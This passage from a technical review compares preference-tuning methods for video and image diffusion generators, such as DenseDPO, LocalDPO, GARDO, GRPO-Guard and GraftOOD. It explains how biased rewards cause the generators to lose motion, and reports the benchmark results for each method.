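With both corrections, the tuned generator's videos had as much motion as the untuned one's and scored 3.5 points higher overall. On Wan2.1-1.3B, the VBench total rose from 83.96 to 85.71, compared with 84.82 for VideoDPO and 85.07 for DPO with labels from VideoReward. In a human evaluation of 100 groups of clips, raters preferred McSc to supervised training and to VideoDPO on motion, visual quality, instruction-following and overall.

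The table does not isolate the effect of the weights. The VideoDPO row matches the published VideoDPO result, which used that method's own labels, whereas the McSc rows use labels from the new reward model. That model judges movement as one of its aspects, so it may have chosen winners with more motion. The table lacks a run with the new labels and equal weights, which would separate the effect of the weights from that of the labels.

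The three McSc rows do share their labels, and using both corrections gave 3 to 5 points more Dynamic Degree than using either alone. This is some evidence that the weights help in a real network, where a clip's movement is not a single number. But each setting was run only once, and the simplified calculation gives no reason to expect the gain.

### Two clips from one real video

Wu and colleagues remove the difference in movement before anyone labels the pair. Their method, DenseDPO, starts both clips from the same real video $x$. It mixes the video with two different samples of noise:

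$$x^0_\eta = (1-\eta)\,x + \eta\,\epsilon^0, \qquad x^1_\eta = (1-\eta)\,x + \eta\,\epsilon^1$$

The generator then denoises each mixture, starting at noise level $\eta$ instead of from pure noise. This skips the early denoising steps, which settle the layout and the main movement, so both clips keep the real video's movement and differ in details such as hands and faces. The team drew $\eta$ between 0.65 and 0.8 for each pair, which also cut generation to about 65 to 80 per cent of the usual steps.

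Both clips in a pair need the same noise level $\eta$. When Wu and colleagues used different values, annotators usually preferred the clip that had started closer to the real video. The DPO loss fell quickly on these pairs, but the generated clips did not improve. They suspect that the generator had learned to recognise statistical traces of the noise level, which would be another case of shortcut learning.

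Because the two clips follow the same action, annotators can also compare them second by second. A five-second clip may have a good first half and a distorted second half, and in more than 60 per cent of the pairs each clip was better in at least one segment. Let $l_f$ be 1 if the first clip is better in segment $f$ and −1 if the second is, and let $d_f$ be the change in prediction error on that segment. The loss over $F$ segments is

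$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\beta\sum_{f=1}^{F} l_f\,\big[\,d_f(x^0) - d_f(x^1)\,\big]\right)\right]$$

Tied segments drop out of the sum. Suppose the first clip is better for two seconds but has a distorted arm in the third. That third second is labelled −1, so if an update raises the generator's error on it by 0.03 and changes nothing else, the sum changes by −0.03 and the loss falls. Ordinary DPO uses a single label for the whole clip, which would mark the first clip as the winner. The same update would then raise the loss, penalising the generator for moving away from the distorted arm.

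### Motion with and without segment labels

The team tuned an in-house generator in three ways. The first was ordinary DPO on 30,000 labelled pairs. The second used 30,000 matched pairs with one label per clip. The third, DenseDPO, used segment labels on 10,000 of the matched pairs. Dynamic Degree is a VBench metric, and VisionReward scored text alignment and visual quality.

| Tuning | Dynamic Degree, MotionBench | Dynamic Degree, VideoJAM-bench | Text alignment, MotionBench | Visual quality, MotionBench |
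|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.69 | 84.16 | 0.261 | 0.112 |
| Ordinary DPO | 72.55 | 80.25 | 0.355 | 0.172 |
| Matched pairs, one label per clip | 79.95 | 84.69 | 0.347 | 0.152 |
| Matched pairs, segment labels | 84.73 | 85.38 | 0.359 | 0.179 |

On MotionBench, matched pairs recovered about two thirds of the movement that ordinary DPO had lost, and segment labels recovered the rest. On VideoJAM-bench, a set of 128 prompts with difficult movement, matched pairs alone recovered the lost movement.

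DenseDPO needed 10,000 labelled pairs, compared with 30,000 for whole-clip labelling, but labelling every second of its pairs took about as long as choosing one winner in each of the 30,000. The amount of usable data was also similar, because ties left only about 10,000 of the whole-clip pairs usable, while over 80 per cent of the segment-labelled pairs had at least one decided segment.

Human raters compared clips for all the VideoJAM-bench prompts and found that DenseDPO's had significantly more motion than those from ordinary DPO, with about equal text alignment, visual quality and temporal consistency. They also preferred DenseDPO in all four respects to a model trained on matched pairs with whole-clip labels. These ratings are stronger evidence than Dynamic Degree alone, because raters can see whether extra displacement is movement or deformation.

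Further runs on VideoJAM-bench support the idea that the pairing protects movement. Reversing 40 per cent of the decided segment labels at random lowered visual quality from 0.376 to 0.250, but Dynamic Degree only fell from 85.38 to 84.27. Halving the number of labels had a similar effect, with a Dynamic Degree of 84.25. If the two clips move alike, a wrong label trains the generator to prefer the wrong hand or face but gives it little information about how much to move.

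Matched pairs do not fully prevent the loss of motion, however. VisionReward's score for motion was 0.680 before tuning. It fell to 0.622 when VisionReward chose the winners in matched pairs, and to 0.621 when GPT o3, a general reasoning model from OpenAI, chose them. With human labels for whole clips it fell to 0.652, and with human labels for segments it stayed at 0.680. Small differences in movement evidently remain within matched pairs, or training reduces motion in some other way.

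GPT o3 agreed with human labels on 70 per cent of one-second segments but only 53 per cent of whole five-second clips. When trained on GPT o3's segment labels, DenseDPO kept a motion score of 0.672 and came close to its results with human labels, though it used five and a half times as many videos.

### The quality cost of matched pairs

Matched pairs with one label per clip produced worse text alignment and visual quality than ordinary DPO, and some clips had oversaturated frames. This may be because the pairs are less varied, since the two clips in each pair show nearly the same scene. Wu and colleagues propose a second cause, which follows from the DPO gradient.

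Large parts of a matched pair are almost identical and look like the original footage. DPO lowers the error on those parts in the winner and raises it in the loser. These effects would cancel if the two errors were equal, but a distorted arm in the loser also disturbs the network's predictions elsewhere in the frame, so the error on the shared parts tends to be larger in the loser.

Suppose the correct value for a shared pixel is 1.0, and the network predicts 0.9 in the winner and 0.8 in the loser. Training on the winner pushes the prediction towards 1.0 in proportion to its error of 0.1, while training on the loser pushes it away in proportion to its error of 0.2. If a weight update affects both predictions equally, it therefore moves them away from the correct value. The generator then becomes worse at producing the parts of the clip that were already good.

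To check the assumption about errors, Wu and colleagues blurred a central patch covering 6.25 per cent of the latent in each of 5,195 real images. They then measured the error of the image generator FLUX outside the patch, where the blurred and original latents were identical. The error was higher for the blurred version and grew with the strength of the blur. The experiment confirms the imbalance between winner and loser, but it involved no training, so it does not show how much of the quality loss the imbalance caused.

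Segment labels reduce the problem by removing tied seconds from the loss, but they cannot remove the shared background within a decided second. Combining the segment labels into one label per clip by majority vote gave a visual quality of 0.342, almost the same as ordinary whole-clip labels on matched pairs (0.341), compared with 0.376 for DenseDPO. The benefit therefore comes from training on separate segments, not from annotators judging short segments more accurately.

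### Real footage against generated clips

All the pairs so far contain two generated clips, so the winner can be no better than the generator's own output. *RealDPO* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a real clip as the winner. Its dataset holds about 5,000 hand-checked stock videos of everyday actions such as eating, walking and sport. CogVideoX-5B generates three clips from each video's caption, each starting from different noise. These clips are always the losers, so no one has to label the pairs.

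The preference pairs are unlikely to favor stillness, because the winner shows a real action that someone has verified. The team also updates the reference model as a slow moving average of the tuned generator, whereas ordinary DPO keeps it fixed.

The motion ratings in the table come from people who ranked the outputs of all five generators. LiFT weights training examples by a learned reward, and the VideoReward run uses ordinary DPO on generated pairs.

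| Tuning of CogVideoX-5B | Dynamic Degree | Human rating of motion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.56 | 65.56 |
| Supervised training on real clips | 66.67 | 59.11 |
| LiFT | 38.89 | 65.00 |
| DPO with VideoReward | 50.00 | 57.22 |
| RealDPO | 55.56 | 71.00 |

RealDPO left the amount of movement unchanged, and people rated the movement more highly. Supervised training increased Dynamic Degree the most, but people rated the resulting motion lower than the untuned generator's. In one of its clips, a person's limbs collapse, which may also add to the measured displacement. Every Dynamic Degree in the table is a multiple of 1/18, so the test set may have been very small, and a single clip could change the score by more than 5 points.

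Automatic scoring did not confirm the raters' preference. On the same prompts, Qwen2-VL scored RealDPO at 91.67 per cent for motion, the untuned generator at 90.22, and both LiFT and DPO with VideoReward at 92.00. On a second set of prompts, RealDPO scored slightly below the untuned generator.

Real and generated clips differ in many ways besides motion, including texture, lighting and compression, and DPO can lower its loss by learning any of these differences. In *Mind the Generative Details*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of real and generated clips with 63,000 real videos and the smaller CogVideoX-2B. Training barely changed imaging quality (0.659 to 0.658) or the overall VideoReward score (7.79 to 7.78). They attribute the failure to the large gap between the two kinds of clip.

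The two results may be compatible. RealDPO's automatic scores also changed little, and its clearest gain was in human rankings, which Huang and colleagues did not collect for their version. The RealDPO videos also showed only human actions, where the generator makes large, consistent mistakes in movement.

### Regenerating part of a real clip

Huang and colleagues narrow the gap with LocalDPO, in which the loser is a damaged copy of the winner:

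1. The program draws a random closed shape on the first frame of a real video and shifts and rotates it through the following frames. This gives a mask in space and time.
2. It adds noise to the whole clip, at a level between 0.75 and 0.95.
3. The untuned generator denoises the clip. After every step, the program keeps the generator's result inside the mask and restores the original clip, with the matching amount of noise, outside it.

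The losing video is the same as the real video except in the masked region, where it contains any mistakes the generator made. The method needs one generated clip per pair and no labels.

The main term of the loss is a DPO loss that counts errors only inside the mask $M$:

$$e^M(x) = \frac{N}{|M|}\,\big\lVert M\odot(v-v_\theta)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of positions in the whole latent and $|M|$ is the number inside the mask. If the mask covers a tenth of the clip, the loss multiplies the error by ten, so small regions count as much as large ones. Another factor raises the strength of the loss from 1 to 2 as the noise level used for the damage increases.

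This comes close to the pixel-level labels that Wu and colleagues describe as ideal for matched pairs, because the shared parts of the clip drop out of the main term. An ablation on CogVideoX-2B also fits their analysis. Training on the damaged pairs with an ordinary whole-clip DPO loss lowered imaging quality slightly, from 0.659 to 0.652. Adding the masked loss and a small amount of supervised training raised it to 0.708. The final version still includes the whole-clip loss at full weight, so some of the unwanted push on shared regions remains.

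The effect on motion is less clear. The two clips in each pair move identically outside the mask, and the winner has real motion inside it, so the pairs do not obviously reward stillness. However, the main automatic measure of motion is VideoReward's motion-quality score.

| Generator | VBench prompts, before | VBench prompts, after | VideoJAM prompts, before | VideoJAM prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
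| CogVideoX-2B | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 1.60 | 1.67 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Wan2.1-1.3B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

The score fell for one generator, rose for another and was mixed for the third. Since it can also rise when a clip loses movement, these changes don't show whether the tuned generators move more. In a study with 20 participants and 50 prompts, raters preferred LocalDPO's CogVideoX clips to those from supervised training and ordinary DPO on motion quality and the other criteria. This suggests that the movement looked better, but it doesn't show how much movement there was.

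Huang and colleagues' method also beat a baseline they call DenseDPO on most measures. Their version of DenseDPO generated the two clips from different random seeds and used VideoReward to label the frames. It lacked the matched movement and human labels of Wu and colleagues' method, so its results are not a test of that method.

### Asking annotators about motion

Annotation guidelines can also include motion as a criterion. For *Reward Lightning*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 30,000 pairs from the generator they wanted to tune. Five professional annotators judged the pairs on visual quality, motion dynamics and agreement with the prompt. Wu and colleagues' annotators had no criterion for motion.

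Listing motion as a criterion helps only if training keeps that judgement separate or gives it enough weight. If annotators consider three criteria but record a single winner, flaws in the moving clips can still outweigh a preference for movement, as in the worked example.

The *Reward Lightning* team used the pairs to train a latent reward model, to which they added 12,000 pairs of real and generated videos with the real one always preferred. These pairs are so easy to tell apart that the model began to rely on superficial differences and lost sensitivity to finer ones. The team therefore limited how much an easy pair could contribute. If $\Delta r$ is the score difference between winner and loser, and $\mu$ is a running average of that difference on the harder pairs, an easy pair contributes

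$$-\log\sigma\left(\min(\Delta r,\ \mu)\right)$$

If the harder pairs differ by 0.8 points on average, a real video that already scores 3 points above a generated one produces no further update. The reward model agreed with human choices on 72.24 per cent of test pairs with this limit and 62.15 per cent without it. When trained without real videos, it agreed on 65.12 per cent. Using real videos as winners therefore helped only when training stopped widening margins that were already large.

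The team then used this reward while training a generator to produce clips in four steps instead of the usual 80 network evaluations. On image-to-video prompts, adding the reward raised motion quality from 72.92 to 75.39, slightly above the original slow generator's 74.64. This measure combines smoothness with Dynamic Degree, so the gain could come from smoother motion, more motion or both.

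## Limiting how far the reward can move the generator

A developer can also keep a biased reward and limit how far tuning moves the generator. The simplest ways are to penalise distance from the original generator and to stop training early. Both reduce the loss of motion, but static clips still score higher, so training keeps pushing the generator towards them.

### KL penalties and early stopping

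With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best solution multiplies the odds of a still clip by $e^{g/\beta}$, where $g$ is its advantage in score. If $g$ is positive, this factor exceeds 1 however large $\beta$ is. In the earlier example, tuning at $\beta=0.1$ reduced average motion by 4.5 pixels, from 12. At $\beta=0.4$, the loss is only 1.1 pixels, and the share of dynamic clips falls from 60 to 45 per cent instead of to 11. But the penalty applies to everything the reward measures, so any other quality that follows the same formula also improves only a quarter as much.

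Early stopping has a similar drawback, because training may end before the generator has learned the useful part of the reward. It may also come too late to preserve motion. Fu and colleagues found a large loss of motion with Flash-GRPO even though the HPSv3 score had barely risen.

On still images, KL penalties delay hacking. *PRDP* (2024) describes tuning on 45 animal names, with an aesthetic score that ignores the prompt as the reward. DDPO, which had no KL penalty, eventually produced similar images for every animal, while a method with a KL term kept the images matched to their prompts.

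*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measured the drawbacks of a penalty in tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with DiffusionNFT. GenEval was the reward, and HPSv3 was a held-out check. The paper measured variety as the average distance between the features of images made for the same prompt.

| Tuning | Steps | GenEval | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
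| No penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 5.66 | 11.78 |
| KL penalty | 400 | 0.72 | 11.51 | 13.87 |
| KL penalty | 1,200 | 0.90 | 10.04 | 13.70 |

The penalty kept HPSv3 from collapsing, but training took three times as many steps to approach the same GenEval score, and HPSv3 was falling by then. Variety still dropped by more than a third.

The best strength for the KL penalty also varies between models. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), SDXL produced good images with a KL weight of 10, while the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1. Each setting took 32 GPU hours to test. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) adapts the penalty during training rather than fixing it in advance. Adding this to DiffusionNFT led to fewer images with blank white backgrounds while keeping the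 reward high. *iADD* (2026) reports that a KL penalty made hacking less likely but gave a worse balance of reward and variety than its own method without one.

### Repairing GRPO's clipping

GRPO already limits each update by clipping the ratio of a sampling step's new probability to its old one. An upper limit on the ratio restrains updates towards above-average samples, and a lower limit restrains updates away from below-average ones. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that the upper limit has almost no effect in flow models.

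The cause lies in the Gaussian noise that GRPO adds to each step. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of that noise, $\epsilon$ the noise actually drawn, and $\Delta\mu$ the old mean of the step minus the new one. The logarithm of the ratio is then

$$\log r = -\frac{\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2}{2s^2} - \frac{\Delta\mu\cdot\epsilon}{s}$$

The second term averages zero, but the first is negative whenever the mean has moved. If the step is a single number whose mean has moved by one standard deviation, the log ratio averages −0.5 and only 31 per cent of ratios are above 1. In practice the shifts are far smaller, but so are the limits on the ratio, which Flow-GRPO sets at 0.0001 on either side of 1.

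During Flow-GRPO training, Wang and colleagues found no ratios above the upper clipping limit at any denoising step. Many fell below the lower limit, but only at the last step, where the noise is smallest. Clipping therefore restrained some updates away from poor samples but no updates towards high-scoring ones, even when the high scores came from an error in the reward.

GRPO-Guard corrects the ratio in two ways at once. It adds back the missing term, so that the log ratio averages zero, and multiplies by $s$, so that the spread depends less on the noise level:

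$$\log \hat{r} = s\left(\log r + \frac{\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2}{2s^2}\right) = -\Delta\mu\cdot\epsilon$$

One pair of limits now works for all steps. In Flow-GRPO, gradients at low-noise steps were about 20 times as large as those at high-noise steps, so a few steps dominated training. A second change divides each step's loss by the step's length, which reduces this ratio to about 2.5.

GRPO-Guard was compared with Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and with DanceGRPO on FLUX, and both methods in each pair were trained for equally long. The quality score is the average of HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, scaled so that the untuned generator gets 1.

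| Generator | Reward | Reward reached, standard | Reward reached, GRPO-Guard | Quality, standard | Quality, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Medium | GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SD 3.5 Medium | Text rendering | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| SD 3.5 Medium | PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX | GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX | Text rendering | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

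GRPO-Guard reached nearly the same rewards with less damage, and on FLUX it removed all the measured damage. Human raters who compared 100 pairs of images on the GenEval and text-rendering tasks also preferred its image quality. The PickScore row is less informative because quality scores rose there even with standard training, although the images had distorted bodies and nearly identical faces. The three preference models did not detect these faults.

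These experiments all used still images, so they did not measure motion. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot remove hacking that comes from the reward model itself, and a preference for still clips comes from the reward model. Their method also works by clipping probability ratios, so it cannot be applied to DiffusionNFT and FlowAWR, which do not use these ratios and which removed the most motion from Wan2.1-1.3B.

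### GARDO's selective penalty

A KL penalty on every sample also holds back samples that deserve their high scores. GARDO applies it only where the reward looks doubtful. Two further reward models, an aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, score each image but do not train the generator. Let $w$ be the share of the other images in the batch that an image beats on a given score. If $R$ is the training reward and $\hat{R}_1$ and $\hat{R}_2$ are the two additional scores, the image's uncertainty is

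$$U = w(R) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[w(\hat{R}_1) + w(\hat{R}_2)\right]$$

An image that beats 95 per cent of the batch on the training reward but only 30 and 40 per cent on the other two has an uncertainty of 0.60. If it beats 95 per cent on all three, the uncertainty is 0. At first, the penalty applies to the 10 per cent of images with the highest uncertainty. This share grows or shrinks by a tenth when the batch's average uncertainty leaves the range of the previous 20 epochs.

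GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current generator whenever the KL distance passes a threshold, and at least once every 100 updates. Otherwise the penalty would keep growing as the generator improved, until it blocked further progress. To preserve variety, the algorithm multiplies the advantage of each above-average image by its distance from the most similar image in the group.

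The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 GRPO steps on GenEval. The run with a uniform penalty also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which, according to Pref-GRPO, inflates small score differences.

| Tuning | GenEval | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GRPO, uniform KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
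| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO reached the full reward and avoided most of the loss in HPSv3, ending slightly below the untuned generator's score. It also had the highest variety of all. With DiffusionNFT in place of GRPO, GARDO raised HPSv3 to 12.17, but variety fell to 14.57.

He and colleagues tested only images and left video as an open question, because running the additional reward models on it would take a lot of compute. Motion bias is a second difficulty, because GARDO detects an error only if the additional scores do not share it. VisionReward's score, for example, rose as FlowAWR removed the movement from Wan2.1-1.3B's clips. With VisionReward as the additional score, GARDO would probably leave many still clips unpenalised. An optical-flow score would be more likely to flag them. Resetting the reference is also risky, because a small bias can accumulate from one reset to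 the next.

### DDRL's anchor to data

*Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (2025) replaces the reference model with a set of data. The method, DDRL, starts from a weakness of the usual penalty, which training measures on the generator's own samples. According to NVIDIA, the reference model fails to constrain samples that lie outside its training distribution, where hacking tends to lead. In their survey of GRPO methods, Liu and colleagues write the new objective as

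$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

This is the forward KL distance, which averages over the data, whereas the usual reverse distance averages over the generator's output. The penalty is therefore large if the generator stops producing something the data contains. In practice, the extra term is the ordinary diffusion loss on real or synthetic examples.

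The choice between the reverse and forward distances affects how much motion survives tuning. Suppose half of the clips move, both in the data and in the original generator's output. If tuning reduces that share to 5 per cent, the reverse distance is 0.49 and the forward distance is 0.83. At 0.1 per cent, the reverse distance is still only 0.69, but the forward distance is 2.76 and would grow without limit as the share approached zero. If still clips score 0.3 higher than moving ones and the penalty weight is 0.1, the best solution has 4.7 per cent moving clips under the reverse penalty and 14.0 per cent under the forward penalty. Halving the weight to 0.05 lowers these shares to 0.2 and 7.6 per cent.

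DDRL's anchor should therefore prevent a complete collapse, although the generator in this example still loses most of its movement. The calculation also assumes that training on data teaches the generator how often clips move. Earlier results cast doubt on this. Ordinary training on real footage halved SVD's Dynamic Degree, and CoRe's frozen-reward run lost more than half of its own even with a flow-matching loss on dataset clips.

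The DDRL experiments used more than a million GPU hours and about 10,000 human evaluations, far more than most work on this problem. But DDRL's developers define reward hacking as lower quality, excessive stylisation and reduced variety. A clip can avoid all three and still be static, so avoiding them would not show that DDRL preserves motion.

### A moving reference for video

Zheng, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation*, applied a changing KL penalty to video. Their method, SAGE-GRPO, tunes HunyuanVideo 1.5 on VideoReward's three scores. A penalty tied to the original generator would eventually prevent it from improving, they argue, while one tied only to the previous update would let many small steps add up to a large drift. They therefore combine two references:

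$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \beta_{\text{pos}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta_{\text{vel}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{k-1})$$

Here $\pi_{k-1}$ is the generator before the latest update, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a copy that the algorithm renews every $N$ updates. The first term limits how far the generator moves between renewals, and the second limits each step. Neither limits the total distance from the original generator. After the first 100 updates, the published rule lowers the penalty's overall weight when the KL distance is well above its target, which loosens the limit when the generator is moving fastest.

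SAGE-GRPO also adds less noise during training, because excess noise makes the sampled clips jitter and their rewards less reliable. Flow-GRPO calculates the noise for a step from the noise rate at the start of the step, but the rate falls during the step. For a step from noise level 0.9 to 0.8, this makes the standard deviation of the noise 23 per cent too large. SAGE-GRPO instead integrates the rate over the whole step.

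The team tested two sets of reward weights. One weighted visual quality, motion quality and text alignment equally, and the other halved the weights on visual quality and motion quality. The table gives the unweighted sum of the three scores and the motion quality score by itself.

| KL penalty in SAGE-GRPO | Sum, equal weights | Sum, more weight on text | Motion quality, equal weights | Motion quality, more weight on text |
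|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | −0.12 | −0.41 | −0.60 |
| Original generator as reference | 0.22 | 0.29 | −0.53 | −0.44 |
| Two moving references | 0.22 | 0.81 | −0.42 | −0.24 |

The untuned generator's sum was 0.07. The two moving references gave the best result of any method when text alignment had more weight, but with equal weights they did worse than training without a penalty. Zheng and colleagues conclude that emphasising text alignment reduces hacking and gives more stable gains. Their other results support this only in part, because giving text alignment more weight lowered the sum in three of the four methods trained without a KL penalty. It also lowered PickScore, which was not part of the reward, in eight of nine comparisons, though usually by very little.

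A better reason to expect more weight on text alignment to protect motion comes from the motion ladder, where freezing an edited clip raised VideoReward's motion quality score by 0.52 and lowered its text alignment score by 0.59. If the overall score is the sum of the three parts, visual quality rose by 0.10. Freezing then raises the total by 0.03 with equal weights, but lowers it by 0.28 when the weights on visual and motion quality are halved. This protection comes from changing the reward, not from the KL penalty.

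Zheng and colleagues did not measure Dynamic Degree or otherwise quantify how much movement the videos contained. Their automatic evidence on motion comes from a motion-quality score that was also part of the training reward. In a study with 29 raters and 32 prompts, SAGE-GRPO won between 71 and 79 per cent of comparisons on motion quality against three other GRPO methods. The study did not include the untuned generator, so it cannot show whether tuning reduced movement.

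### GraftOOD's external clips

Fu and colleagues measured the loss of motion directly and tried to reverse it. Their method, GraftOOD, builds on FlowAWR, which generates a group of eight clips for each prompt and compares their rewards. In some groups, GraftOOD replaces a few of these clips with stored clips from other generators and treats the stored clips as good examples. Training needs only the finished clips, not the denoising steps that produced them.

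For a prompt with examples, let $\delta$ be the share of external clips in the group. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\delta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{own}}\big\lVert v_\theta - [\,v_{\text{old}} + \hat{A}\,(v - v_{\text{old}})\,]\big\rVert^2 + \delta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ext}}\lVert v_\theta - v\rVert^2$$

As in DiffusionNFT, $v$ is the velocity of the re-noised clip and $v_{\text{old}}$ is the sampling copy's prediction. The first term trains on the generator's own clips, each with a coefficient that depends on its reward:

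$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{e^{R_i/\gamma}}{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{R_j/\gamma}} - 1$$

Here $m$ is the number of the generator's own clips in the group, and $\gamma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the batch. If four clips score 0, 0, 1 and 2 standard deviations above some baseline, their coefficients are −0.67, −0.67, −0.10 and 1.44, so the prediction moves towards the last clip and away from the others. The second term is the ordinary training loss on external clips, which has the same form as the first term with a coefficient of 1. No reward model scores the external clips during training, so those with a lot of motion are not penalised for it.

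Fu and colleagues prove that the best prediction for a noisy clip $x_t$ mixes two velocity fields:

$$v^\dagger = (1-w)\,v^*_{\text{own}} + w\,v_{\text{ext}}, \qquad w = \frac{\delta\,p_{\text{ext}}(x_t)}{(1-\delta)\,p_{\text{own}}(x_t)+\delta\,p_{\text{ext}}(x_t)}$$

The field $v^*_{\text{own}}$ is the result of reward tuning alone, and $v_{\text{ext}}$ is the field that would generate the external clips. The weight $w$ is the probability that $x_t$ came from an external clip. If four of the eight clips are external, a noisy clip that is three times as likely to have come from those four as from the other four gets a weight of 0.75.

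A KL penalty only reduces how far the reward moves the generator, whereas the external clips exert their own pull, which depends on the noise level. In almost pure noise, the two sources look alike, so $w$ is close to $\delta$. With less noise, the source becomes easier to recognise and $w$ moves towards 0 or 1. The external clips can therefore influence every generated clip in the early denoising steps, when its main movement forms. However, the proof assumes an ideal network and applies only to prompts that have external clips. Any benefit for other prompts depends on the network generalising.

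### How GraftOOD's examples were chosen

The set of examples, GraftSet-Video, contains 9,588 clips, four for each of 2,397 prompts. Fu and colleagues selected clips with an HPSv3 score above 7 from public datasets for video reward models, then filled the gaps with new clips from stronger generators such as Seedance and Kling. The clips average 9.7 on HPSv3, compared with 4.7 for the output of untuned Wan2.1-1.3B.

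As the team acknowledges, HPSv3 is barely sensitive to motion, so the filter could not select for lively clips and may have selected for calm ones. The published statistics on the set cover its sources, scores and prompts but not how much its clips move. The motion in the clips presumably comes from the stronger generators that made them. The high HPSv3 scores also mean that the clips have the kind of appearance the reward favours, which may explain why adding them lowers the reward so little.

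### Motion regained and reward lost

In the main experiment, one group in six contained four external clips. Fu and colleagues also added the same clips to Flash-GRPO and DiffusionNFT. The untuned generator has an HPSv3 score of 4.70 and a Dynamic Degree of 48.61.

| Optimiser | HPSv3, reward only | HPSv3, with examples | Dynamic Degree, reward only | Dynamic Degree, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
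| Flash-GRPO | 5.11 | 5.31 | 28.67 | 58.26 |
| DiffusionNFT | 7.23 | 6.55 | 14.24 | 41.12 |
| FlowAWR (GraftOOD) | 8.10 | 7.32 | 4.86 | 44.41 |

GraftOOD recovered 90 per cent of the Dynamic Degree that FlowAWR lost and kept 77 per cent of FlowAWR's gain in HPSv3. VisionReward's score hardly changed, at 5.08 compared with 5.11, and text alignment improved from −0.65 to −0.45. VideoReward's motion-quality score fell from 0.47 to −0.07 as the movement returned. This fall is consistent with the motion ladder, although the score's name suggests it would rise.

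Weaker optimisation could explain part of the recovery in motion, since examples replace clips that the reward would have scored, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. DiffusionNFT without examples reached an HPSv3 score of 7.23, almost the same as GraftOOD's, yet its Dynamic Degree was only 14.24. An earlier FlowAWR checkpoint with an HPSv3 score of about 7.3 would be a cleaner comparison, because it would show how much motion early stopping alone can preserve.

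Dynamic Degree also does not measure whether the regained movement looks right, and deformed subjects may have inflated the Flash-GRPO figure. Fu and colleagues did not ask people to compare the clips.

They also varied the number of external clips in a group and the share of groups that contained any.

| External clips per group | Groups with external clips (%) | External share of all training clips (%) | Dynamic Degree | HPSv3 |
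|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16.7 | 8.3 | 44.41 | 7.32 |
| 4 | 33 | 16.5 | 45.72 | 6.94 |
| 4 | 50 | 25.0 | 48.68 | 6.68 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 4.2 | 31.41 | 7.60 |
| 2 | 50 | 12.5 | 45.72 | 6.54 |
| 1 | 33 | 4.1 | 33.93 | 7.36 |
| 1 | 50 | 6.3 | 46.76 | 7.13 |

When half of the groups each included four external clips, Dynamic Degree returned to the untuned generator's level, but HPSv3 fell to 6.68 and VisionReward's score fell to 3.97. Far fewer clips were enough to restore most of the movement, and adding more mainly reduced the reward.

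How the external clips are spread across groups also seems to matter. Putting one external clip in half of the groups gave more movement and a higher HPSv3 score than putting four in a third of them, despite using fewer than half as many external clips. This may be because a group with one external clip still has seven of the generator's own clips to compare, while a group with four has only four. The pattern is not consistent, though, because when half of the groups had external clips, two per group did worse on both measures than either one or four.

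## Checking whether motion has been restored

GraftOOD restored most of the Dynamic Degree that reward tuning had removed, and several other remedies have had similar results. A higher score means that more clips contain measurable displacement, but it doesn't measure whether viewers would find that movement natural.

### What Dynamic Degree counts as movement

RAFT estimates the displacement that best matches one frame to the next, whatever caused the change. If a generated scene is completely still but the picture wobbles, turning by 1.5 degrees between sampled frames, points near the corners of an 832 × 480 frame move by 11 to 13 pixels. That is enough to pass the threshold of 11.25. Flicker can have a similar effect, because RAFT can register a change in brightness as displacement.

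*Enhancing Autoregressive Video Generation via Representation Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that Dynamic Degree measures detected movement, which need not be plausible. *CreativeVR* (2025), a method for repairing distorted footage, nevertheless reports a Dynamic Degree of 94.44 and concludes that its clips have "stronger and more realistic motion". The score doesn't show that the motion is more realistic, and it is at most weak evidence that the motion is stronger, because it ignores how far a clip exceeds the threshold. Because only about a quarter of the frame pairs must pass, a five-second clip can move for a second and a half, freeze for the rest and still count as dynamic.

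Some prompts describe scenes that should hardly move, such as a sleeping cat or a bowl of fruit. A generator that animates these scenes scores higher on Dynamic Degree but follows the prompt less well. *VBench* (2023) uses a separate set of prompts for static scenes to measure flicker.

### How the VBench total hides a frozen generator

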